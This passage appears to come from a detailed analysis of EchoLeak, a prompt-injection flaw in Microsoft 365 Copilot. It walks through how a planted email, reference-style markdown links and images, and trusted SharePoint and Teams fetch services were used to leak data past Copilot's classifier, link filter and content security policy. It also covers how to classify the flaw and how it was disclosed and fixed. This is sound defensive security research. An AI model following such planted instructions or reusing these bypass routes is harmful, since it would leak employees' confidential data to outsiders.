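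Aim Labs found a simpler gap, which lay in markdown, the notation in which Copilot writes its answers. Markdown has two main ways to write a link. In the inline form, the address comes directly after the label:

```
[Project plan](ADDRESS)
```

In the reference-style form, the label has a tag, and a separate line gives the address that belongs to the tag:

```
[Project plan][1]

[1]: ADDRESS
```

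A link labelled "Project plan" looks the same on screen whether it is written in inline or reference-style form. Copilot's filter removed external inline links but did not recognise reference-style ones, which still displayed as working links. According to Ravia, shorter reference-style links, which use the label as the tag, also got through.

Willison credits Microsoft with filtering inline links and concludes that its developers forgot the lesser-known reference-style links. He was relying on Aim Labs' account, but the behaviour fits his explanation. The mistake is easy to make because a simple filter searches for square brackets followed by parentheses, and reference-style links do not contain that pattern.

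The two parts of a reference-style link can also be far apart. The CommonMark specification, which defines a standard version of markdown, describes reading a document in two steps. The program first finds the large units, such as paragraphs and lists, and collects the definitions that connect tags to addresses. It then uses the complete set of definitions to find the links inside those units, along with other elements. A filter that examines an answer one line at a time cannot determine where a tagged label leads.

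The filter and the display parsed the same text by different rules, a mismatch that security researchers call a parser differential. Microsoft could have closed this particular gap by adding a search pattern for reference-style links. But to be safe, the filter would still have needed patterns for every notation the display accepted, including any added in later updates.

A sounder design checks the links after the display program has worked out what they are:

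1. The program parses the whole answer, which turns every link into a label and a final address, whatever notation the model used.
2. It compares each address with a list of allowed targets and removes any link that is not on the list.
3. It builds the page from the checked result, without going back to the original text.

Reddy and Gujral recommend a list of approved domains and a restricted set of markdown features. According to Checkmarx's *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents*, Google says that the markdown sanitizer in its Gemini assistant identifies external image addresses and does not display them.

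Link redaction is deterministic, whereas the injection classifier is probabilistic. Microsoft counts its blocking of known leak routes, including certain untrusted links, among its deterministic defences, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. But the guarantee covers only what the program recognises. Copilot's filter missed reference-style links, so the attack got past it whenever the model followed the email and wrote the link. A corrected rule stops that form of link every time.

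Redaction could also remove links that employees wanted. In spring 2025, while it was still working on EchoLeak, Microsoft relaxed the rule. Gandhi (2025) announced in *SafeLinks Protection for Links Generated by M365 Copilot Chat and Office Apps* that Copilot Chat no longer removed links that appeared in the material behind an answer. Checking links when the user clicked them partly replaced redaction. Customers with Microsoft Defender for Office 365 received its Safe Links protection, and others received a built-in check of the address's reputation. Microsoft scheduled the change from late March to late May.

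A link made by EchoLeak's method might not have qualified for the exemption, because the model adds the secret to the address, so the full address appears nowhere in the source material. But if Copilot compared only the domain, the link would have matched the attacker's email. The new check when the user clicks would also have been weak against a fresh attacker domain with no bad reputation. Checkmarx makes this criticism of Google's similar link protection in Gemini. Checkmarx reported that Gemini could still leak data through a link the user clicks, and Google closed the report in October 2025 as infeasible to fix.

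### Images load without a click

Aim Labs next replaced the link with an image, which the browser would request without a click. Marketers have long used this automatic loading to find out when a recipient opens an email, by including a tiny image whose address is unique to that recipient.

A markdown image is written like a link with an exclamation mark in front. Copilot's filter removed inline external images but missed reference-style ones, as it did with links.

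Microsoft had already dealt with a related leak in Bing Chat, deterministically blocking the use of markdown images to leak data after Rehberger reported it. It says it also looks beyond each reported flaw to protect against the general class, including variants. This work had not covered Copilot's reference-style images, a variant of the same technique.

An image address on the attacker's own server still did not work, because the content security policy that Microsoft sent with the Copilot page blocked the browser from requesting it.

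### What the content security policy allowed

A content security policy (CSP) lets developers control what a page can fetch or execute, with separate rules for scripts, fonts, images and other kinds of content, according to *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026), a draft from the web standards body W3C. The image rule, img-src, lists the sources from which the page may load images. If a policy has no image rule, the browser applies the policy's default rule, and if that is missing too, the policy places no limit on images.

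The browser checks an image's address against the list before it sends the request. The check has to come first because the request itself carries the data. In the Leeds example, attacker.example is not on the list, so the browser would send nothing and the secret would stay in the employee's browser.

The image rule applies only to requests that load images, so it did not affect Aim Labs' link variant, in which an employee clicks a link and the browser opens a new page.

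W3C warns developers to treat CSP as an additional layer that reduces the harm from injected content after other defences fail, not as the first line of defence. In the image variants of EchoLeak, the classifier and link redaction had already failed, so the policy was the last automatic barrier between the data and the attacker.

Aim Labs published the image list from the Copilot page. It has 43 lines, but the last 14 repeat earlier ones, so only 29 entries are distinct. The repetition does not weaken the policy, though it suggests that somebody joined two lists without removing the duplicates. The list includes Bing, SharePoint, Teams, Power Apps, Power Automate, Microsoft's Designer and a LinkedIn media server.

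Eleven of the 29 entries begin with a wildcard, an asterisk that stands for any subdomain. An entry for `*.example.com` allows `images.example.com` and `a.b.example.com`, but not `example.com` itself, so a site must list both to allow both. Microsoft's list has two entries for Bing, one for the main domain and one for its subdomains.

The SharePoint wildcard was especially broad because SharePoint Online customers have their sites on subdomains of the same domain, and an attacker can become a customer too. The list therefore allowed images from an attacker's own SharePoint site.

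A policy can also limit an entry to a particular file or folder on a server. None of the published entries did this, so the browser would accept any address on a listed server, whether it led to an icon or to a service that did something else.

### How a trusted server passed the data on

Aim Labs could now make the employee's browser send a request containing the secret to any server on the list. The team still had to find a server that would pass the secret to an outsider.

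SharePoint was the obvious place to start, because an attacker who could run a program on a SharePoint site could record the addresses that browsers requested. But SharePoint Online no longer lets customers run their own server code on its pages, and it does not pass values from an address on to Power Automate, Microsoft's tool for automated tasks. Ravia reports that the team then found a SharePoint service that fetches outside content from an address the caller supplies, so that a page can embed it.

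This is a server-side fetch, a request that a trusted service makes on a caller's behalf to an address the caller supplies. In the SharePoint variant, the data left in these steps:

1. The model wrote an image whose address pointed to the SharePoint service. Inside it was a second address, on the attacker's server, that contained the secret.
2. The employee's browser found SharePoint on the list and sent the request.
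3. SharePoint's server read the inner address and requested it.
4. The attacker's server recorded that request, including the secret.

The policy did not affect the third step because it restricts what the employee's browser does with the Copilot page, not what SharePoint's servers do.

Because the service belonged to the attacker's site, this variant worked only if the employee had signed in to SharePoint and accepted an invitation to that site.

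For the Teams variant, Aim Labs found a Teams service that also retrieved outside addresses but needed no invitation. Reddy and Gujral describe it as a preview service. Chat programs often use such services to show a preview of a linked page, which would explain why this one accepted outside addresses. The remaining steps were the same as with SharePoint, except that a Teams server made the final request.

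Reddy and Gujral classify the Teams step as server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker gets a server to send requests to addresses the attacker chooses. Attackers often use SSRF to reach systems inside a company's network that they cannot contact directly. In EchoLeak, the request instead went outward, from a server the browser trusted to one it did not.

### Open redirect or server-side fetch

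Willison describes the last step differently. He writes that the Teams domain hosted an open redirect, and that this is all an attacker needs to get around the policy. An open redirect is a service that sends the browser to another address, which anyone can choose. The employee's browser would then contact the attacker's server itself, whereas with a server-side fetch Microsoft's server would do so.

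Only one of the two accounts is consistent with W3C's rules for redirects. When a server redirects an image request, the browser checks the new address against the list of allowed domains before following it. If Teams had redirected the browser to attacker.example, the browser would have blocked the request because that domain was not on the list. An open redirect on a trusted domain is therefore not enough to get an image request to an unlisted server, at least in a browser that follows the standard.

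Aim Labs reported that the Teams variant worked while the content security policy was in force. Ravia writes that the SharePoint server made the request on the client's behalf and that the Teams address had "the same outcome". Reddy and Gujral also describe Teams retrieving the attacker's address for the client. These accounts match the standard and Willison's does not, so the request is correctly described as a server-side fetch.

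Reddy and Gujral write that the attacker's log might show a request from either Microsoft's servers or the victim's own internet address, which leaves some doubt about how the data left. A request from the victim's address would fit a redirect, which the content security policy would have blocked. They did not run the attack, so their remark is not evidence that the browser contacted the attacker directly.

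A browser loading an image will follow a redirect if the content security policy also allows the new address. Ravia also makes the small error of writing that it will not. A test for WebKit, the browser engine in Apple's Safari, checks that an image loaded through a redirect appears. Ravia's conclusion still holds, because a redirect to the attacker's server would have failed anyway.

The WebKit test also shows that restricting the list to certain folders gives only limited protection, because after a redirect the browser checks the server's name but ignores the folder. If a policy allowed images from only one folder on the Teams server, and another listed server had a redirect service, an attacker could use the redirect to reach parts of the Teams server outside that folder, including a service that fetches external addresses.

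In the link variant, the employee's computer connected to the attacker's server, so a company firewall that blocked unknown domains might have stopped the leak. In the Teams variant, the computer connected only to Microsoft, and the company's network records would have shown traffic to Teams, which is routine where Teams is in use. Blocking the attacker's domain on the company's network would not have helped, because the request to that domain came from Microsoft's servers.

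Reddy and Gujral recommend that image lists avoid wildcards and include only the sources an application needs. Without the SharePoint wildcard, the browser would have rejected the attacker's SharePoint site. Removing the Teams wildcard would have stopped the Teams variant only if Microsoft had also left the server that ran the fetching service off the new list. To judge whether a server is safe to list, the list's author has to know what every service on it does with the addresses it receives, even if a trusted company runs it. Bing, which was also on the list, served the same purpose in an attack disclosed in 2026, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

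### What the employee would have seen

The email also suppressed the source citation that could have made the employee suspicious. It told its "recipient" never to refer to the message and gave compliance as the reason.

Like the rest of the email, this line looked like ordinary business text, a confidentiality notice, but the model could treat it as a rule about what to leave out of the answer. It worked because Copilot relied on the model to mention its sources, and the attacker could already influence the model. The email's instructions would not have affected a separate program that listed every retrieved message. Reddy and Gujral suggest that the interface should show when an answer includes an external source.

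With the reference gone, the employee had little to notice. Reddy and Gujral write that the employee would have seen what looked like a broken link or image. This is also an inference, but a plausible one, because the attacker's server did not have to return a picture and browsers commonly show a small icon or replacement text when an image fails to load. Employees see broken images often enough that few would report one.

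EchoLeak might not have shown the user an image at all. Checkmarx tested a similar leak in a Microsoft product it calls Copilot Chat, apparently the assistant for programmers. No picture appeared in the recorded conversation, but the request still reached the researchers' server. Because this was a different product, the test shows only that a request can leave without a visible image.

Someone would first have needed a reason to investigate, but an investigator would have had somewhat more evidence than the employee. According to Microsoft, Copilot stores its conversations in a hidden folder in the user's mailbox, which compliance administrators can search. If the stored answer kept the image's address, it would show both the stolen text and the server that received it. The attacker's email might also still have been in the mailbox.

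### The three variants and how much they could carry

The three variants differed in which safeguards they had to bypass, which computer contacted the attacker, and what else the employee had to do.

| Variant | XPIA classifier | Link redaction | Content security policy | Computer that contacted the attacker's server | User action besides asking Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link | Bypassed by wording | Bypassed with a reference-style link | Image rule did not apply | The employee's | Click the link |
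| SharePoint image | Bypassed by wording | Bypassed with a reference-style image | Bypassed through a listed SharePoint domain | Microsoft's SharePoint server | Sign in to SharePoint and accept the attacker's invitation |
| Teams image | Bypassed by wording | Bypassed with a reference-style image | Bypassed through a listed Teams domain | Microsoft's Teams server | None |

No published account reports how much text a single URL carried. The maximum would depend on the lowest length limit among the browser, the Microsoft service and the attacker's server. A rough estimate is still possible using conservative, assumed numbers.

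Suppose that the whole address can have 2,000 characters and that the names of the two servers and other fixed parts take up 200. That leaves 1,800 characters for stolen text. If an average English word has five letters, the capacity depends on how the model writes the spaces:

- With a hyphen between words, each word takes 6 characters, so the address holds 1,800 ÷ 6 = 300 words.
- With each space written as a three-character code, as web addresses often require, each word takes 8 characters, so it holds 1,800 ÷ 8 = 225 words.
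- In base64, every 3 characters of text become 4, so the address holds 1,800 × 3/4 = 1,350 characters, or again about 225 words.

One address could therefore carry roughly half a page of text. An 8,000-character limit would allow 975 to 1,300 words by the same calculation. An answer could also contain several images, but a row of broken ones would be easier to notice, and the model would have to copy more text correctly.

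Half a page per answer is too little to copy a company's archive, but it is enough for a password, a salary or the terms of an acquisition. The attacker did not have to know which of these was in the context, because the email instructed the model to pick out the most sensitive item. Each later question that retrieved the email could send out another half page.

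## What kind of flaw it was: prompt injection, command injection or "LLM scope violation"

Microsoft, Aim Labs and outside researchers largely agree on what happened in EchoLeak, but they classified the flaw differently. Each classification places the fault somewhere different and suggests a different fix.

### Microsoft's label

GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, reproduces Microsoft's official record of the flaw, in which Microsoft describes it as "Ai command injection" and assigns it to CWE-74. A CVE number identifies an individual flaw in a product. CWE-74 is a category in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of types of software weakness maintained by the research organisation MITRE.

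MITRE's *CWE-74* covers programs that build a command or other structured text from outside input without neutralising special elements that change how the next component interprets the text. In one of MITRE's examples, a program inserts a username into a command that lists files. An attacker enters a semicolon and a delete command instead of a name, and the operating system runs both commands.

The EchoLeak email had no equivalent of the semicolon, because it was ordinary business English and a language model has no grammar that marks some words as commands. David C notes that people first reported prompt injection as command execution, but that the underlying problem turned out to be more fundamental. CWE-74 better fits a later step in the chain, when Copilot's output contained reference-style markdown, a special notation that Copilot's filter failed to neutralise and the display software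 interpreted. Microsoft's wording suggests that it had the email in mind when it chose CWE-74, but the record gives no reasons for the choice.

MITRE discourages using CWE-74 for real vulnerabilities because the class is so abstract, and GCVE's *CWE-74* notes that people often choose it when a narrower class would fit. A narrower class, MITRE's *CWE-1427*, had existed since November 2024. It covers products that build prompts in a way that leaves the model unable to tell a user's input from the developer's instructions. According to GCVE's *CWE-1427*, GitLab used that class in February 2025 for a flaw that let an attacker steal the contents of a private issue through prompt injection.

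Even CWE-1427 is not an exact match. MITRE cautions that the root cause of indirect prompt injection may be misplaced trust in third-party text, which might need a different weakness class.

### The OWASP lists

OWASP, a foundation that publishes lists of common software flaws, has one for applications built on language models. Ravia writes that EchoLeak could come under three of its entries (LLM01, LLM02 and LLM04) but that LLM01, prompt injection, fits best. He does not name the edition, but he probably used the 2025 list, where LLM02 is sensitive information disclosure and LLM04 is data and model poisoning. In the 2023 list, LLM04 is denial of service, which is unrelated to EchoLeak. Poisoning fits only loosely, since the email entered the collection that Copilot searches but did not change the model.

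Reddy and Gujral used the 2023 list, in which LLM02 means insecure output handling. Both analyses therefore cite LLM02 for EchoLeak but mean different flaws by it. Reddy and Gujral classify each step separately, and also apply OWASP's 2021 list for web applications:

| Step | OWASP list for language models (2023) | OWASP list for web applications (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Outside email carries instructions | Prompt injection | Injection |
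| Copilot retrieves the email | Excessive agency | Broken access control, insecure design |
| Model writes an external link | Insecure output handling | Injection, insecure design |
| Model writes an external image | Sensitive information disclosure | Server-side request forgery, or none if the browser blocks the image |
| Teams service fetches the attacker's address | Insecure output handling, sensitive information disclosure | Server-side request forgery, insecure design |
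| Model omits the email as a source | Overreliance, possibly insecure output handling | Security logging and monitoring failures |

The long mapping shows that the chain relied on ordinary web flaws as well as on the model's behaviour. Some of the matches are strained, though. Access control in the usual sense did not break, because Copilot is meant to retrieve mail and the employee was allowed to read the email.

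OWASP has since revised the list again. According to Respan, a software vendor, the 2026 edition's entry on prompt injection says there is no clean equivalent to the parameterised query.

### Aim Labs' argument for a new name

Ravia accepts indirect prompt injection as the best existing label but considers it too coarse. His team's term, "LLM scope violation", describes what the planted instructions do. They come from an untrusted source and make the model "attend to trusted data in the model's context without the user's explicit consent". The scope in question is that of the email, which called for information from outside itself. His argument runs as follows:

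1. Planted instructions can look like a request to a human reader, so a filter that examines the text alone will have trouble recognising them.
2. Defenders therefore need guardrails that operate while the application is running and target the techniques attackers use.
3. "Prompt injection" covers too many techniques to give such a guardrail a definite target.
4. EchoLeak's central technique was to make an outside email draw on inside data. This breaks the principle of least privilege, which gives each part of a system only the access that its task requires.
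5. A name for this technique would help defenders build a guardrail against it.

Ravia supports the case for narrower names with a precedent from conventional software. A buffer overflow happens when a program writes past the end of a fixed block of memory. If that block is on the stack, the flaw is called a stack overflow, and the excess data can overwrite the address the program returns to after the current function, letting an attacker choose what runs next. Compiler developers responded with the stack canary, a value placed between the block and the return address. The program checks this value before it returns and stops if it has changed. The overflow still happens, but in most circumstances the attacker can no longer exploit it.

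The precedent shows that a narrow name can lead to a good defence, but not that this one will. A canary works because the return address has a known position and the program can make an exact comparison. A language model has no equivalent check, because everything in the context can influence each word it writes, and no stored value records that a stranger's email caused a salary to appear in the answer. Nor can "attend" have its technical meaning in the definition, because a model attends to the trusted data in its context whenever it writes an answer. A guardrail would have to infer the violation from the text, or other software would have to track where each piece of information came from.

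### The confused deputy

Ravia also compares the email to a low-privilege program that uses a "suid binary" to reach privileged resources. On Unix systems, a program normally runs with the rights of whoever starts it. A suid program runs with its owner's rights, often the administrator's, so that ordinary users can do specific tasks such as changing their passwords. If the program has a flaw, a user may be able to use those rights for other purposes.

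Security engineers have an older name for this kind of failure, the "confused deputy". Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could tell the company's compiler, a program that translates source code, where to write its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. A user gave the billing file's name as the place for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the file.

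Hardy attributes the loss of the billing file to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler should have written the debugging output with the user's rights and the statistics with its own, but it had no way to specify which rights it was using. Hardy proposed using capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and authorise its use. To direct the debugging output to the billing file, the user would have had to supply a capability for that file, which the user did not have.

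Whether EchoLeak was a confused deputy attack depends on whose command Copilot was carrying out. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy as an agent that is permitted to use a resource when the user who started the task is not. In EchoLeak, the employee started the task and was allowed to read the stolen data, so the attack doesn't meet this definition. If the stranger who sent the email is treated as the user instead, it does, because the stranger had no right to the data and Copilot did.

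The substitution is reasonable, since the stranger's text determined where the data went. *Silent Egress* (2026), a study of similar leaks through web pages, uses the term "confused deputy" in this broader way, with the web content as the less privileged party. It notes that, unlike in the classical case, the uncertainty is about what the user intended, because the agent cannot reliably separate the user's request from instructions in the content it fetched.

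David C also recommends treating prompt injection as a confused deputy problem, but calls language models "inherently confusable". Tymshare's programmers could attach rights to a file name because the compiler received it as a separate input. A model has no separate inputs, so David C concludes that developers can only reduce the risk and limit the damage. He likes the rule of lowering the model's privileges to those of whichever party's information it is processing. Applied strictly, this rule would stop Copilot from using internal files in any answer that also drew on a stranger's email.

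### Willison's objection and the lethal trifecta

Willison rejected Aim Labs' term on the day it appeared. He thought the pattern was not new and did not particularly need a name, since all prompt injection stems from a model's inability to take into account where its text came from.

Willison is right about the cause, because Aim Labs' definition adds no mechanism to indirect prompt injection. A narrower name can still be useful, as "stack overflow" was, even though a stack overflow has the same basic cause as any other buffer overflow. The disagreement is therefore about whether the term "scope violation" makes possible a defence that "prompt injection" does not. Aim Labs offers its own guardrail as evidence. Ravia says it protects against scope violations but gives no test results.

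Willison (2025) distrusts guardrail products in general, and in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* he calls a claimed catch rate of 95% a failing grade in web security. If a guardrail has a 95% chance of catching each of 20 differently worded attacks, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

His own term describes the system under attack instead of the attacker's technique. An assistant has the lethal trifecta if it combines the following capabilities, all of which Copilot had:

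- Access to private data. Copilot could read the employee's mail, files and chats.
- Exposure to untrusted content. Anyone could send an email to the mailbox that Copilot searched.
- A way to communicate externally that an attacker could use to steal data. An image in Copilot's answer served this purpose.

Removing any of the three would have stopped EchoLeak. The ability to send data out was the easiest to overlook, because Microsoft had not designed images as a means of communication. Willison counts any feature that can make a web request as a way to send data out, including one that loads an image or offers a link to click. He lists Microsoft 365 Copilot among more than a dozen affected products and writes that vendors usually responded by blocking the route the data took. After such a fix, Copilot would still have access to private data and exposure to untrusted content, so another route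 out would make it vulnerable again.

The trifecta is a coarse test. Most useful office assistants can access private data and read messages from outsiders, so in practice the result depends on whether they can also send data out. Willison's rule does not help a developer find the ways data could get out.

### Where the definition is unclear

A planted instruction can do harm without leaking anything. If a supplier's email makes Copilot describe the supplier's own offer too favourably, that is prompt injection, but it is not a scope violation because Copilot has used no inside data. If the email instead makes Copilot leave the finance team's objections out of a project summary, the supplier has influenced how Copilot uses inside data. Aim Labs' definition arguably covers this, because it does not require data to leave the organisation. The lethal trifecta does not cover it, because one of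 its three elements is a way to send data out. In its severity classification for AI systems, Microsoft calls an injection that only influences the output a "content-related issue".

Consent is harder to define when the user asks Copilot to act on an outside email. An employee who asks it to check a supplier's invoice against the company's orders has agreed to combine outside text with inside data, so ordinary use of the order records is not a violation. But the invoice might also contain an instruction to add the company's bank details to a link. If consent covers everything in the email, this attack is not a violation under the definition. If it covers only the documents the user named, many harmless requests become violations, because people rarely list the files they want Copilot to use. A workable rule would have to tie consent to a particular action and particular data, and Ravia does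 not set one out.

An attack that takes only the chat history is easier to classify as an LLM scope violation, because the history is part of the model's context. Copilot does not have to search for the earlier conversation, so a defence that only kept internal documents out of answers that use an outside email would leave the history exposed.

The history also shows that the word "trusted" is ambiguous. Ravia describes privileged data as data that originates within the organisation. Suppose the employee had earlier asked Copilot about a confidential offer from a customer. The offer came from outside, so Copilot should not obey instructions in it, but the company still has to keep it secret. If a stranger's email leaked that offer, the harm would be the same, but the leak would not count as a scope violation under Ravia's description. A defence needs to record separately who may give instructions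 and who may receive each piece of data.

### What the choice of name affects

The names direct a developer's attention to different parts of the system:

| Name | Where it puts the fault | Defence it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Command injection (CWE-74) | Special notation reaches a component that interprets it | Filter or neutralise the notation |
| Prompt injection | The model cannot separate instructions from data | Mark outside text, train the model to ignore its instructions, detect attacks |
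| LLM scope violation | Outside text makes the model use inside data | Keep the sources apart, or detect when one draws on the other |
| Confused deputy | The assistant uses its rights on behalf of the wrong party | Limit those rights to what that party may do |
| Lethal trifecta | The assistant combines dangerous capabilities | Remove one of them |

Reddy and Gujral's study adopts the term "LLM scope violation" and includes a table of which defences should stop it. The defences they expect to work are separating outside text from inside text, using only internal sources by default, restricting the output's format and requiring human review. They mark stricter rules on image sources as not applicable to the scope violation but effective against the zero-click leak. A developer who treated the scope violation as the whole problem could therefore miss a defence that would have prevented the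 leak. The table deserves limited weight because it is theoretical, according to its caption, and the study involved no experiments, although the accompanying text refers to "our tests".

Vulnerability records have mostly kept to existing terms. Microsoft's part of the EchoLeak record, last updated in February 2026, still lists CWE-74. GitLab filed another flaw under CWE-1427 in October 2026, according to GCVE. The *Common Weakness Enumeration* page from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists 29 vulnerabilities in that class, the most recent from November 2026.

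Researchers still use the older idea of the confused deputy. It appears in *Silent Egress* and in the subtitle of *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), a paper on software frameworks for AI agents. Willison had filed 30 posts under "lethal trifecta" by September 2026, though that measures only his own use of the phrase. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) uses the word "scope" for a different failure, in which an assistant retrieves data that its user has no right to see.

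## Disclosure and the server-side fix

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak before the public learned of it. Most of the evidence about the months before disclosure comes from Adir Gruss of Aim Security, who described them to Goldman for Fortune, and from the CVE record, which has exact timestamps. Microsoft appears not to have published its own timeline. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft's public advisory on the flaw and Aim's findings came out on the same Wednesday.

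| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About three months, probably up to January 2025 | Aim's researchers reverse-engineer Copilot | Goldman |
| January 2025 | Aim Labs finds the flaws and reports them to the Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC), which handles such reports | Goldman |
| 9 April 2025 | Microsoft reserves the number CVE-2025-32711 | GCVE |
| April 2025 | Microsoft attempts a first fix | Goldman |
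| May 2025 | Microsoft finds further security issues around the flaw | Goldman |
| May 2025 | Microsoft completes the fix on its servers | Reddy and Gujral |
| 11 June 2025 | Microsoft publishes its advisory and Aim Labs its findings | SecurityWeek |
| 14 June 2025 | CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, dates its assessment of the flaw | GCVE |

Microsoft assigns the CVE numbers for its own products, and reserving one only sets it aside for later use. The 9 April reservation therefore does not show that Microsoft had a fix by then, although the first attempt at one came the same month.

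Accounts of that attempt differ. Goldman, citing Gruss, writes only that Microsoft "initially attempted a fix in April". The Decoder reports that Microsoft rolled out a first fix that month, whereas TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* reports that Microsoft had a hotfix ready in April but delayed it after its engineers found more vulnerabilities in May. Customers would have had some protection from April by The Decoder's account, but none until May by TechSpot's. Both outlets appear to be retelling Goldman's Fortune article, so its vaguer wording is safer to rely on.

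TechSpot also reports that Microsoft's first attempt to block EchoLeak's pathways failed because AI behaves unpredictably. Gruss made a similar remark in Fortune, but it follows a sentence about Microsoft's efforts to prevent this type of flaw. He may have meant the safeguards Copilot already had when Aim Labs attacked it, not the April fix.

Microsoft published the advisory the day after its regular monthly release, according to Sophos' *June Patch Tuesday digs into 67 bugs*. The Fortune article is timestamped 8:00 a.m. Eastern (12:00 UTC), and the CVE record went public at 13:22 UTC.

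Aim Labs probably published Ravia's write-up on 11 June 2025, although the copy on Cato's website is dated 31 May, eleven days before Microsoft's advisory. Infosecurity Magazine calls it a June 11 report, and Goldman wrote on that day that Aim had revealed the flaw "today". The copy of Microsoft's advisory in exploitDog, a Russian vulnerability database, also lists the flaw as not already public. The Cato page is at least partly a later version, since it describes Ravia as head of Cato AI Labs, and its date could be that of a draft.

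### The delay

Aim Labs reported the flaws in January and published them on 11 June, 131 to 161 days later, depending on the exact date of the report. Many security researchers give a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. Under a strict 90-day limit, Aim Labs would have published between 1 April and 1 May, almost certainly before Microsoft had finished the fix.

Microsoft finished fixing EchoLeak sometime in May, 90 to 150 days after receiving the vulnerability report, and the announcement followed 11 to 41 days later. Press reports, including Goldman's, state that the fix took five months, but that figure better fits the time to publication.

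Gruss called the time taken "on the (very) high side of something like this". He told Goldman that the vulnerability was so new that Microsoft needed time to bring in the right teams and teach them about it and its mitigations. He also said MSRC had called the finding "super groundbreaking". In its statement to Fortune, Microsoft thanked Aim but gave no reason for the delay.

Novelty can explain only part of the time the fix took. Microsoft had dealt with Rehberger's email-borne attack on the same assistant the year before, and that fix also took from February to July. The number of separate parts involved is at least as likely a cause. Ravia writes that Aim Labs reported several attack chains, that the main one combined three distinct vulnerabilities, and that the team found others during its research. They involved Copilot's filters, its web page, SharePoint and Teams, which are probably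 maintained by different groups in a company of Microsoft's size. Fixing one part could also leave another route open, which would fit the further problems in May.

According to Goldman, Aim decided to wait for a complete fix before publishing, in the hope that other vendors with similar flaws "will wake up". Waiting had a drawback, because a deadline normally puts pressure on the vendor and lets customers defend themselves if the fix is late. But customers could not install a fix for EchoLeak themselves, so early publication would have given attackers a working method while leaving customers with few options. They could have switched Copilot off, or perhaps kept outside email away from it. How much the silence harmed them therefore depends on whether a setting to exclude outside email existed in early 2025, which Aim's accounts leave unclear.

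### A fix that customers did not install

When a company runs software on its own computers, a flaw stays open until the vendor releases an update and the company installs it. Installation can take months. Microsoft runs Copilot as a hosted service that customers connect to. It operated the classifier and the Teams service, and it supplied the Copilot page, sending the content security policy each time a browser loaded the page. Microsoft could correct all of these itself, and every customer then used the corrected version. At most, an employee who had left the page open would have kept the old policy until reloading it.

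A server-side fix removes the delay in installing an update, but customers cannot check the result. An ordinary CVE record names the affected versions and often the first safe one. The EchoLeak record has only a dash in place of a version number, because customers of a hosted service have no version to look up. Researchers often learn what a vendor changed in installed software by comparing the program before and after the fix, but outsiders cannot do that with a hosted service. Attackers lose this source of information too, since they use the same comparisons to work out how to attack anyone who has not updated.

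EchoLeak received a CVE number even though customers had nothing to do. In Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024), Lisa Olson of MSRC explains that cloud providers used to disclose a flaw in their services only if customers had to act. Microsoft announced in that post that it would issue CVE numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services even if customers did not have to act. The CVE programme had recently changed its rules in the same direction, advising the organisations that assign numbers to do so if a flaw could cause significant harm, *or* if it requires action or a risk assessment by somebody other than the supplier. Olson stresses the "or" because it brings in serious flaws that the supplier has already corrected.

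Microsoft accepted that some customers would not want to spend time on such notices. It added a column to its vulnerability list showing whether customers need to act, and an "exclusively-hosted-service" tag that lets them filter these records out. The EchoLeak record has this tag.

The programme's rule is a recommendation, and Microsoft promised CVE numbers only for flaws that it rates critical itself. A CVE number also guarantees very little detail. Microsoft describes EchoLeak in a single sentence, as AI command injection in Copilot that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. From this, a customer could not tell that the attack began with an email or that it sent data out in the address of an image.

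According to the change history in an OpenCVE database, the record originally listed CWE-77, the weakness class for command injection, which explains the wording of the description. Microsoft replaced CWE-77 with the broader CWE-74 on 20 February 2026.

### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft has published very little about the fix itself. The advisory, in exploitDog's copy, states that the vulnerability has "already been fully mitigated" and that the purpose of the CVE is transparency. This standard text also appears in Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* and Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129*, the entries for two later Copilot flaws, and doesn't explain how Microsoft fixed this one. A Microsoft spokesperson told Fortune that the company had updated its products and was "implementing additional defense-in-depth measures", meaning further layers of protection in case one fails, but did not name the measures.

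The most likely place for a technical account was MSRC's post on indirect prompt injection, published in July 2025, about a month after the disclosure. The post doesn't mention EchoLeak or its CVE number. In the closest passage, Microsoft describes blocking leaks through markdown images and certain untrusted links but gives no dates for those steps. Copilot was already removing outside links in 2024, so the passage may describe protections that EchoLeak bypassed.

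Reddy and Gujral make two claims that go further than Microsoft's, and neither is well supported. They write that the patches "reportedly introduced" options to restrict Copilot, but they cite no report. They also state as fact, again without a source, that Copilot now strips reference-style links and embedded images from outside content before the model reads it. Writing about two months after the disclosure, they acknowledge that some of their conclusions are inferences.

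The second of these changes would not have been enough by itself, because the model, not the attacker, wrote the finished link. If a filter removed link notation from incoming mail but left Copilot's answers unchecked, an attacker could still try describing the notation in words to get the model to produce it.

The most important fix would have been to recognise reference-style markdown in Copilot's answers, which would have stopped all three variants as Aim Labs demonstrated them. Changing the Teams servers' place on the list of allowed image sources would have affected only one variant.

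Microsoft also had a reason to keep the Teams service running, since switching it off would have broken link previews in ordinary chats. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* cites a Microsoft employee's comment on a developer forum that Teams uses the service to retrieve and cache outside images for these previews, which supports Reddy and Gujral's description of it as a preview service. Microsoft is therefore more likely to have restricted what the service accepts or which pages may load images from it. Neither company has confirmed any of these changes.

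The promised additional measures are just as hard to identify. In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced the Defender filter that quarantines emails containing malicious instructions for AI assistants. The filter adds a layer in front of Copilot's own classifier. But it came 13 months after the promise and only some customers receive it, so the spokesperson probably did not have it in mind.

### "No customers were affected"

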